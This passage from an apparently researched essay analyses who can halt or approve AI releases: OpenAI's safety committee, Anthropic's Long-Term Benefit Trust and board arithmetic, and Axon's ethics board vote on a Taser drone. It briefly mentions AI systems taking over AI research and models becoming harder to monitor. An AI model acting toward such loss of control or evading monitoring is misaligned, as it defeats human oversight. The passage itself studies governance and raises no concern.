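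In an extreme case, Christiano would vote to halt every release and each of the other members would favour halting with probability 0.4. The committee of five would then stop 52 per cent of releases. Without him, the committee of four would have stopped the same share under an approval rule, but only 18 per cent under a halting rule. Depending on the rule, his appointment could therefore leave the number of halts unchanged or nearly triple it, assuming all members were present.

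It might also make the SSC harder to predict. In the halting-rule example, someone who always guessed that the committee of four would allow a release would be right 82 per cent of the time. With the committee of five, always guessing the same outcome would be right at most 52 per cent of the time. An outsider who knew how Christiano would vote would still have to guess how the other four would split.

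He is unlikely to vote that way. He joined because he thought the company could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, an odd reason for someone who planned to oppose everything. If his votes follow the evidence, his statement is more useful to a forecaster, because it suggests that poor results on alignment tests, such as those of GPT-6.1 Astra, would worry him more than an ordinary product defect.

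It is harder to predict votes from his estimates. Much of the danger he describes comes from AI systems taking over AI research, with each generation helping to build the next. OpenAI could reach that stage using models it never releases. A member with this concern might accept a well-guarded public release but object to what the company does internally, which the SSC has a duty to oversee but less explicit power to halt.

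For Christiano to be the median member, two colleagues would have to be more cautious than he is. That is unlikely on loss of control but possible on other questions. Nakasone's experience at Cyber Command might make him stricter than Christiano about a model's hacking abilities, or more willing to give defenders access to them. Seligman or D'Angelo might be stricter about harm to young users, which the committee also oversees. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the risks, but members could still disagree about a release.

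Christiano may influence the committee more through his knowledge than through his vote. He can tell the other members which test results to doubt. Studies of appeal judges suggest that a single member with a different view can change what colleagues decide, even when the final vote is unanimous. Christiano has also argued that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify, a standard that the committee's confidential proceedings do not meet.

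### Members who serve on both boards

If the membership is as it appears, three of the five members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, are also directors of the company. With full attendance, they can outvote Kolter and Christiano on any proposal. Kolter and Christiano can stop a release by persuading one of the three. Before Christiano joined, Kolter needed to persuade two of them if halting a release required a majority vote, or one if approving it did.

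In November 2025 the two boards had the same members except for Kolter. Not For Private Gain calls this overlap one of the main weaknesses of the new structure. The critics doubted that even conscientious directors could always remember which organisation they were serving, and warned that the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors would mean little if its own directors were loyal mainly to the company.

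The Foundation's financial stake in the company adds to the problem. The Foundation owned 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The critics argue that this deadline could bias the SSC towards speed. The duty to consider only the mission is meant to prevent that, but a director could reason that more money for a charity serves its mission. The memorandum excludes shareholders' financial interests but does not specify how this applies when the shareholder is the charity itself.

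The committee has some protections. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The company's shareholders can remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of them in any twelve months, but they cannot remove anyone from the Foundation's board. A committee member who angered investors could therefore lose a seat on the company's board and still vote on the next release.

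Both states also required that, by late October 2026, a second Foundation director besides Kolter not sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment, seven weeks before the deadline, meets Delaware's version of the condition if he is not a director of the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had joined both boards, but the Foundation's announcement describes him as only a non-voting observer on the company's. California's version, however, refers to "at least one current" director of the Foundation. If that means someone who was already a director in 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of his colleagues had to give up a seat on the company's board.

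The members also have limited time, since they are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to give the SSC full-time staff and outside experts, and urged the attorneys general to require a written record of each important decision. One of its signatories, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee if it could hire staff. Without its own staff, the committee depends on what OpenAI's employees tell it.

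### The dismissed researchers' letter

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three of the employees who worked on these questions. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, warning that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They appealed to the SSC because it oversees safety at OpenAI, and did not accuse it of any part in the dismissals.

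According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that was investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and says he followed the company's policies at the time. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning easy to monitor, and says that board members and senior executives knew about the work. Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes and had already asked the company to remove her access.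 All three deny leaking information to the press.

The public cannot settle the dispute without the findings of OpenAI's investigation, and both sides could be partly right. The researchers acknowledge that the company was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so they could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule that OpenAI considered clear. Even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who do not know what is allowed. This affects the committee directly, because frightened employees are less likely to tell it about problems that management has played down.

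In the letter, the researchers demand that OpenAI stop pursuing developments that make models harder to monitor while safety depends on monitoring. This would also change how the SSC judges a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. If the SSC had adopted the researchers' standard, it would have had grounds to delay the release, whatever the other tests showed.

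The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon its promise of regular access for outside evaluators. It has not done so. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations can publish their findings independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Their reports could give the SSC evidence about a model from someone other than the people proposing to release it.

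## Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives its independent overseers less direct control over releases than OpenAI does. OpenAI's committee can halt a release itself. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of the directors, the directors oversee the managers, and the managers decide what to release. A trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous can act only through the directors, who are free to disagree.

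The trustees make up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic announced in 2023. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. But Anthropic explained in the announcement that only stockholders can normally elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes directors to put investors first. The Trust is a stockholder with different incentives. It holds Class T stock, a special class that pays nothing but lets the Trust elect and remove certain directors.

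Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its right to elect directors would grow in stages. The trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The company promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them.

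### A majority that lasted a few weeks

Directors elected by the Trust first outnumbered the others on 14 April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic named seven directors in its announcement. In October loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, set out who had elected each of them:

| Director | Position | Elected by |
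|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic, chair of the board | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors' director | Preferred stockholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | Trust |
| Empty seat | Jay Kreps until May 2026 | Trust |

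Kreps resigned a few weeks after Narasimhan arrived, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. The Trust's majority among serving directors therefore lasted seven weeks at most.

The empty seat matters because, under the charter in force that October, the chief executive breaks a tied vote unless he has a conflict of interest. The table below shows the outcome if the Trust-elected directors all vote one way, the others all vote the opposite way, and Dario Amodei has no conflict.

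| Board | Trust-elected against others | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Before Narasimhan's appointment | 3–3 | The others, on Amodei's casting vote |
| All seven seats filled | 4–3 | Trust-elected directors |
| Seven filled, one Trust-elected director defects | 3–4 | The others |
| Seven filled, one Trust-elected director absent | 3–3 | The others, on Amodei's casting vote |
| Kreps's seat empty | 3–3 | The others, on Amodei's casting vote |

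With all seven seats filled, each of the four Trust-elected directors is pivotal. If one is ill or changes sides, the other three lack a majority. The empty seat also leaves them without a majority, although the trustees can restore it with a single appointment.

Anthropic went public in November 2026. The prospectus it filed in October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. Authorised seats include empty ones, so the Trust can have a majority of the authorised seats but only half the votes at a meeting. That is the present position if the trustees have still not filled Kreps's seat.

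The exception for conflicts of interest would matter most in a vote on whether to remove Amodei as chief executive. Nobody would break a tie, so a 3–3 vote would leave him in place. If he stayed out of the meeting, a 3–2 vote would remove him. The three remaining Trust-elected directors might therefore find it easier to dismiss Amodei than to stop a release he supports.

A fifth seat would make the Trust's position much safer. Suppose each Trust-elected director votes for the Trust's view with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, and the other directors always oppose it. With four of the seven seats, the Trust's side wins only if all four vote for its view, which has probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With five seats, it could lose one director's vote and still win, so the probability rises to 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.92.

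Real directors seldom vote in blocs like these. The directors the Trust elects have the same legal duties as their colleagues, and Razavi or either Amodei might well share their worries about a dangerous model. Counting votes by bloc matters in a dispute between the company's public mission and its managers or investors, which is the kind of dispute the Trust exists for.

Under earlier versions of the charter, the Trust's four directors could not always have carried a decision on their own. Certain matters, listed in a private agreement with investors, required the consent of either the investors' director or 61 per cent of the directors, which means five on a board of seven. The September 2026 charter drops this rule, though loops thinks the private agreement probably still gives the investors' director some powers.

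### The median trustee and the median director

If the trustees choose directors by majority vote, their median member decides whom they elect, and so can determine who the board's median director is. On the earlier scale of access to a new model, where 0 is no release and 10 is release to everyone, suppose the median trustee would choose 4 and the three directors elected by stockholders would choose 7, 8 and 9. If the Trust elects four directors who would choose 2, 3, 4 and 4, the full board's choices in order are 2, 3, 4, 4, 7, 8 and 9. The median director would then choose 4, the same as the median trustee.

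Trustees could easily get this wrong by aiming for balance. Directors at 1, 3, 5 and 7 also average 4, but they produce a board of 1, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8 and 9, whose median is 7. When the three directors the Trust doesn't choose are all on the permissive side, the most permissive of its four choices sets the board's position, and making its other three choices more cautious doesn't change that position.

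Trustees can choose the median director, but they can't control how that director votes afterwards. Suppose the more permissive of the two directors at 4 spends a year listening to Anthropic's managers and comes to prefer 6. The board's median is now 6, though no trustee voted for that change. US presidents have the same problem with the justices they appoint. Two of Trump's appointees, Barrett and Gorsuch, helped strike down his tariffs.

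Even a median director who is faithful to the trustees does not guarantee the outcome they want. If management alone writes the proposal, it can still get a director who prefers 4 to accept 8, as in the earlier example.

### Removing directors and replacing trustees

Unlike a president, the trustees can remove the people they appointed. The threat of removal may be enough to keep a director close to the Trust's view. But removing a director does not reverse a release that has already happened. It also creates another empty seat, which would leave the Trust's side with two votes against three while Kreps's seat is unfilled, so trustees who want to use the power need a replacement ready.

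The trustees need to know what the board is doing. Morley and colleagues report that they can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or if the cost would clearly outweigh the benefit. The Trust also receives advance notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. An earlier charter gave it five days' notice before a transfer of half or more of the voting power, which left the trustees little time to meet, agree and replace a director.

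Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees have since chosen their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year, so trustees must often decide whether a colleague should continue. The trust's membership has changed quickly, even though a body that replaces its own members can preserve its outlook for a long time. Of the first five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is still a trustee.

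Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a research institute; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in late October. With four trustees, a vote on a director can tie 2–2. If appointing or removing a director requires a majority, a tie blocks the change.

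For part of 2026 the Trust was apparently even smaller. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July. 杨 listed the other trustees then as Shah, Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* that Anthropic hired Cuéllar in August as its first chief global affairs officer. Stubbs did not join the Trust until October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). If Cuéllar left the Trust when he took the job, three people held the power to elect most of the board for over two months. Two of them could have chosen a director if that required a majority of the trustees in office, but all three would have had to agree if it required a majority of the five seats.

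Cuéllar's move also shows a weakness in the Trust's independence. Trustees own no Anthropic stock, but a trustee who might later work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's decisions. But in the Chinese evidence, independent directors' willingness to dissent varied with their loyalties and career prospects, which is a reason to look at trustees' later jobs as well as their shareholdings.

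Stubbs had a weaker connection to the company. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had helped Harvard's faculty get access to AI models, including Claude. He has scientific training that the other three lack, but none of the four made a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did have such a career, and he now sits on OpenAI's committee.

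### The founders' single share

The flotation added a second centre of power. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds one share of Class F stock, which has no economic value but carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Investors who bought Class A shares on the stock market have the other 49.9 per cent, however many shares Anthropic issues. Under the indices in the first section, the founders' share would have all the power on those matters.

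The founders decide by majority how to cast their votes, so four of the seven are enough. If they cannot agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A 3–3 split among six remaining founders would therefore leave the decision to the other stockholders, though the founders would still have some influence because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares.

The share lapses once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. While three remain, two of them could still direct 50.1 per cent of the vote. After the share lapses, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will split into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. With seven seats, the groups would have two, two and three members, so an outsider who bought control of the ordinary votes could not replace all the ordinary directors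 in one year. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

As long as the founders' share exists, the founders can use it to elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The IPO therefore ended separate investor control of Razavi's seat. If she stays on the board, she will depend on the founders for re-election. Popular AI (*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026) points out that the founders and the Trust can together elect every director.

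The founders' 50.1 per cent share gives them no vote in the Trust's elections and no power to remove directors the Trust has chosen, such as Hastings. Adding that share to the Trust's four seats makes no sense, because the two powers apply to different elections.

The Trust's power has helped the founders in one respect. Because the Trust controls most board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trustees still choose their own directors, but Amodei now helps oversee nominations to the board that is supposed to supervise her.

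### Who can overrule the Trust

From the beginning, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Most changes would otherwise need the agreement of both the trustees and the stockholders (or the board, until the Trust could elect a majority of it). Anthropic called the supermajority power a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, while Fortune (2026) called it a kill switch. The required supermajority grew over time.

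By late 2025 the threshold was 85 per cent of the voting stock. An alternative route required the consent of 75 per cent of the founders' shares, half of the earliest preferred shares and 75 per cent of the other voting preferred shares. Any group with more than 15 per cent of the voting stock could block the first route. If the seven founders had equal holdings, any two of them could block the second, because the other five would have only 71 per cent of the founders' shares. Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, had no voting shares, so they could not take part in either route.

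loops found no provision in the September 2026 charter that would let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any override must be in the agreement that governs the Trust, which was not public at the time.

Since Anthropic's flotation, outside investors can no longer outvote the founders on general matters, even if they all agree, because they hold at most 49.9 per cent of the votes. Anthropic also created a class of stock for employees other than the founders, with votes on "certain limited matters". *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) had earlier described these as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The blogger Mowshowitz read the full prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files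 Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

If he is right, the power to overrule the Trust now lies mainly with Anthropic's leaders and employees rather than its investors. This makes the Trust safer from investors who want faster profits but a weaker check on the founders, who need only their own staff's support. At OpenAI in 2023, employees helped bring back a dismissed chief executive by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees may be able to help their founders against the trustees by voting.

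### Who decides a release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's rules for testing models for catastrophic risks and deciding what safeguards they need. In the 2025 version, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who was in charge of the policy, made the final decision to deploy a model after a full risk assessment. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust before going ahead, but neither body had to approve it. Changing the policy required the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust.

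The trustees have not gained a vote on releases since then. According to Popular AI, the October 2026 prospectus states that the Trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Executives and staff decide how to deploy Claude, and the board supervises them. The founders are also well represented among the executives. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, became responsible scaling officer in 2024.

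For the board, this is a halting rule. Suppose Amodei always supports a release he has approved, and each of the other directors favours halting it with probability 0.4. With six directors, a halt needs four of the other five, since Amodei would break a tie in favour of release, and the probability of a halt is 0.087. If the trustees fill the empty seat, a halt needs four of the other six, and the probability roughly doubles to 0.179. An ordinary appointment would therefore restrain releases more than many changes to the safety policy would.

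The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the Trust. Anthropic has not said publicly that this committee can block a model's release, as OpenAI's committee can. If it could, its rule for ties would matter even more than in a committee of four. If each member again had a 0.4 probability of voting for a halt, the committee would stop 16 per cent of releases if a halt required both votes, and 64 per cent if a release required both votes.

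### Two decisions in 2026

Two decisions Anthropic made in early 2026 might have tested this structure. In February it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind the risks of its models. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general use because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software.

The February decision changed the policy, so it was a matter for the board. But Narasimhan had not yet joined, and the Trust had elected at most half of the directors. If those directors had all opposed the change and everyone else had supported it, they could at best have forced a tie, which Amodei would have broken. The trustees were entitled to give an opinion but could not vote. An outsider who knew the membership could have predicted that management would get the change approved if it wanted it.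 It was harder to predict that management would want the change, because Anthropic had built much of its reputation on the policy.

No director or trustee is on record as dissenting from either decision, and Anthropic has published no minutes or named votes. Even a unanimous vote would be hard to interpret. The directors may have believed that pausing alone would only help less careful competitors, or some may have had doubts but gone along because they would be outvoted, as judges in the minority on an appeal panel often do.

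For a few weeks after 14 April, the four Trust-elected directors had enough votes to restore the commitment. They did not, and according to Mowshowitz the October prospectus still treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together. Either the four agreed with the new policy or they did not think restoring the commitment was worth a fight with the founders. A new director also had little time in those few weeks to join a campaign against management.

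The April decision was cautious, but it is weak evidence that the Trust works. Management imposed the restriction on its own product, so the board had no general release to stop. The same difficulty arose with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's managers held back themselves. Anthropic's managers may have expected objections from the board, or what the model could do may have alarmed them. The company also had commercial reasons to avoid blame for a wave of hacking.

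Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use in June, with additional safeguards. By then Kreps had left and the Trust-elected directors were again three of six. To delay that release, they would have needed the vote of one of the Amodeis or Razavi. Anthropic took Mythos and Fable off the market for a time that month because of a dispute with the Trump administration over the models' cybersecurity, as 杨 reports. The government, which has no seat on the board or the Trust, was a more visible check on these models than either.

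### Is the Trust powerless?

Critics suspected for years that the Trust had little real power. Stockholders could override it, and at first Anthropic did not disclose how large a majority they needed. The agreement governing the Trust was private. The chief executive broke ties on the board, and investors had special rights over an undisclosed list of decisions. Some critics worried more that the trustees might lack the knowledge or time to challenge an AI company, whatever their legal powers. Mowshowitz still thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

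Anthropic argued in 2023 that the Trust was meant to change the directors' incentives, so that a board facing an extreme risk would not put being first to market above everything else. The Trust was never meant, it said, to approve individual products. On this view, a Trust that never intervenes may still be working, because managers avoid proposals that its directors would reject. That is plausible but hard to test from the public record, as it is for any board that approves everything.

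Morley and colleagues also defended the stockholders' override. They argued that nobody had tried such a structure before and that investors needed some protection because the trustees might use their power badly. They thought the trustees' duty to consult the company usefully balanced independence with a close working relationship. They drafted the arrangement for Anthropic, so they are not neutral, and Berger and Simmerman's law firm also advised the company on its flotation. But investors would probably have been less willing to fund a company that gave five outsiders permanent and unlimited control of its board.

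The 2026 filings show that the Trust has a legal right to elect and remove most of the directors. That right does not expire, and public investors cannot vote it away by themselves. The critics were therefore wrong if they meant that the trustees had no formal power. They have a better case on effective power, because the founders can seek employees' support to overrule the Trust, and because the trustees left a decisive board seat empty for more than four months.

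The charter also refers to a separate voting agreement to which the Trust appears to be a party. loops suggests it might commit the trustees to appointing directors in certain ways. Neither this agreement nor the one that governs the Trust was public in early October 2026. If the voting agreement restricts the trustees' choices, whoever negotiated those restrictions also influences who the median director is.

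## Axon's AI ethics board and the Taser drone

Outside experts advised the police supplier Axon from 2018 to 2022. Like Anthropic's trustees, they had no vote on releases. They also lacked the trustees' power to replace the directors who supervise the company's managers. But they voted on whether Axon should test a dangerous product, and most of them later published the count and their reasons. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a vote on a release.

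Axon, which was called Taser until 2017, makes the Taser, a weapon that fires barbed probes and uses an electric shock to make a person's muscles contract. About 94 per cent of US police agencies issue Tasers. Axon is also the country's largest producer of body cameras. In April 2018 it set up an ethics board to advise it on AI products for the police.

### What Axon promised its advisers

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists eleven members from fields such as computer science, privacy, policing and civil liberties. Axon picked the first members, in consultation with some of them. Those members suggested later ones, and the existing board ratified them. Several civil rights advocates declined Axon's invitation to join, some because members had to sign confidentiality agreements. On the day of the first meeting, more than 40 campaign groups urged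 the board to rule out real-time face recognition and to listen to people who had been in prison or suffered police violence.

Axon offered each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings, or $15,000 in all. At its first meeting the board drew up six operating principles, all of them promises by Axon. The most important was that the company would talk to the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns. Axon also promised to explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how customers might misuse them. It did not promise to take the board's advice. The board's purpose was to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products".

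At first Axon kept its promises so thoroughly that its presentations left little time for debate in meetings. In one case members learned about a product shortly before they had to discuss it, though they saw no ill intent. Axon responded by sending material in advance and asking the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to staff the board. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was already a board member and later became chair. His staff then largely set the agenda, but Axon still decided when to announce a product.

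### Advice that was easy to take

In June 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on body cameras. The board found the technology too unreliable under real conditions, and worse at recognising women, young people and people of colour. It would reconsider only once the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups.

Axon agreed at once. Rick Smith, its founder and chief executive, cited "serious ethical concerns" and technical limits, according to Complex. But he had held much the same view before the board reported. In August 2018 he told investors that the technology was not accurate enough for police to act on, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. Axon had also told the board that none of its staff were working on a product that matched faces. Camera batteries could not have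 lasted through a shift of continuous scanning. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon’s Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras* notes that California and Massachusetts were considering laws against the technology.

Axon therefore gave up little by following the advice, and it is hard to tell how far the board changed the company's plans. The board did turn an opinion Smith had given on an earnings call into a public commitment, with conditions for revisiting it. Axon also withdrew a new software tool for collecting data from social media, which is better evidence of the board's influence. Members later counted the withdrawal among their successes, but also said that Axon had rejected their advice on other occasions.

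### Eight votes to four

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. An ordinary Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. The board spent more than a year on the proposal (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023, *Axon’s Project ION*). The board narrowed the question to the use it found most persuasive, a pilot in which police would fly the drone when it was dangerous for officers to approach a suspect.

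The members then designed the safest pilot they could. A person would make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the rules. Officers would have to be at the scene. Local lawmakers would have to authorise the programme, and Axon would disable the drones of any customer that misused them. When the members voted, they assumed that Axon would adopt all these safeguards.

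In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), signed by nine of the twelve members, confirms the count.

Both sides agreed that police shootings, which kill over a thousand people a year in the United States, were an urgent problem and that the drone might prevent some of them. The four supporters thought the safeguards made a trial in a few cities acceptable. The eight opponents doubted that police would follow the safeguards. The country has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, the law often protects officers from personal liability, and many officers dismissed by one agency find work at another. Axon would have learned little from a successful pilot in a well-run department about how other departments would use the drone.

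Nobody knew whether remote Tasers would replace guns or lead police to use more force. Axon agreed to fund a review of the research on ordinary Tasers, but the author's summary is dated December 2022, so the members did not have the finished version when they voted. The review found only three studies designed to measure cause and effect. In Chicago, Tasers increased overall use of force by 10 per cent without reducing the use of guns, although force declined after Axon changed its training. British officers used force 23 per cent more often on shifts with Tasers, but the researchers had not chosen at random which officers carried them. In a Las Vegas training exercise, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force, but they were in no real danger.

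No member was pivotal, because the board would still have opposed the pilot by 7–5 if one opponent had changed sides. Two switches would have produced a 6–6 tie, which is not a recommendation to proceed, and it would have taken three to give the pilot a majority. The vote was advisory, so Smith could ignore it whichever way it went. He was the only veto player in the process, although Axon's directors could in principle have overruled him. On the power indices described earlier, he had all the power and the twelve members had none.

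The opponents expected that Axon might run the pilot anyway, so they insisted on strict controls for a project they had voted against.

### The announcement

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the board's vote, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The drones would be kept in the ceilings of schools and other public places, and a remote operator would fly them towards the attacker using cameras in the building.

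The board had briefly discussed this use but had never evaluated it, and it had not yet given Axon its reasons for opposing the pilot. Axon told the members about the announcement shortly beforehand. *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022) reports that Friedman called an emergency meeting late on Tuesday night, two days before the announcement. "I begged Rick not to go public," he later said in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The members, who had time to object to the plan but not to study it, believed Axon had broken its promise to consult them.

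Smith's switch from police use to schools also raised a question on which the board had no recorded position. The members had deliberately judged the most defensible version of the drone, so those who rejected it were unlikely to accept a version that also required permanent surveillance of children. They also objected that mass shooters often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and that a drone cannot open a door. Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors to let the drone through.

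Smith replied that the public should debate the idea. Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, quotes his call for "a robust public discussion" of how to introduce such drones ethically. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that he thought the drones could save lives and rejected the charge that Axon was exploiting the shootings. He was right that public debate mattered, since twelve advisers bound by confidentiality agreements are no substitute for the public, and the board itself had urged Axon in 2019 to engage with people outside the company. But Friedman pointed out in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* that Axon could not have had a product ready for a couple of years. Waiting a few more weeks for the board's advice would have done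 Axon little harm.

An outsider could have predicted Smith's choice more easily than the board's vote. He had promoted the idea since his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, which includes a fictional scene of a Taser drone stopping a shooting at a daycare centre. The board's deliberations were confidential, and a forecaster who learned of its 8–4 vote against a pilot might well have concluded that Axon would not go ahead.

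### Resignation as a second kind of power

On 6 June nine members announced they were resigning because they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Axon paused the project, saying it would consult more widely. Friedman and colleagues attribute the pause to the resignations. They date Axon's statement to 5 June, a day before the nine members' announcement, so the company presumably already knew they were leaving.

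Smith called it unfortunate that the members had left before Axon had heard or could address their technical questions. They had a similar complaint about him, that he had made his announcement before they could explain their vote. His complaint is less convincing because he chose when to make the announcement.

The resignations halted the project for a time, which the vote had not done. Axon's advisers had no formal power, whereas OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. The advisers' influence probably came from their reputations, which helped Axon present itself as a responsible supplier. Axon could have replaced a single member who resigned quietly, but it could not easily explain why three quarters of its ethics board had left together and published a joint letter.

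At least one of the nine members who resigned had voted for the pilot, since only eight had voted against it. That member could accept a tightly controlled police trial but not the school plan, or not the way Axon had announced it. At least five of the eight opponents also resigned. The members have not published their individual votes, but if all eight opponents resigned, the three people who stayed had all voted for the pilot, and the board had gone from opposing it 8–4 to supporting it unanimously.

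Those three never got to vote, because the board disbanded soon afterwards. The result still shows the main drawback of resigning in protest, which is that the critics leave and the people more comfortable with the company's plans remain. The nine also lost their early view of what Axon was developing, which they had valued because it let them warn legislators and the public. They could resign only once, and although they had pleaded with Smith before the announcement, neither their statement nor their later report mentions a threat to resign. A threat that Smith believed might have delayed the announcement and kept the board intact.

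Axon had agreed to a full public report on the board's decision, and the members were just starting work on it when Smith made his announcement. In January 2023, the nine who resigned published their own report with the Policing Project, explaining the vote. Their confidentiality agreements covered products in development but let them discuss anything Axon had already disclosed.

Axon kept pursuing the project after the pause. By autumn 2022 Smith was trying to win support for armed drones among teachers and policymakers. In April 2023 Axon said it saw long-term opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones for police and military use. Axon had still not shipped a Taser drone, and it promised never to build a lethal one.

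Axon also gave its shareholders a more detailed case for the technology after a foundation proposed that they vote to end the project. It estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 per cent of the fatal shootings in a Washington Post database, and that adding a longer-range handheld Taser could prevent up to 72 per cent of these deaths. The Markup asked how Axon had calculated the figures, but the company did not explain. If they are even roughly right, they support the four members who voted for the pilot. The figures concern people shot by the police, so they are not evidence about using the drone in schools.

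### Google's council of 2019

A dispute over who sits on an advisory body can be enough to end it. On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition to remove her, citing her views on transgender rights and immigration, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

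James was one of eight members of a council that could only advise, so she could hardly have decided anything alone. Her critics objected to the standing the appointment gave her. Google had wanted a range of political opinion, which is a reasonable aim for a company whose products affect everyone. But it also needed its employees and the public to accept the council, and it could not have predicted their rejection by counting likely votes. The civil rights groups had also opposed the membership of Axon's board in 2018. That board survived because the opposition came from outside the company and because the board added members with civil rights experience over the next two years.

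### A new council and a trial in Edmonton

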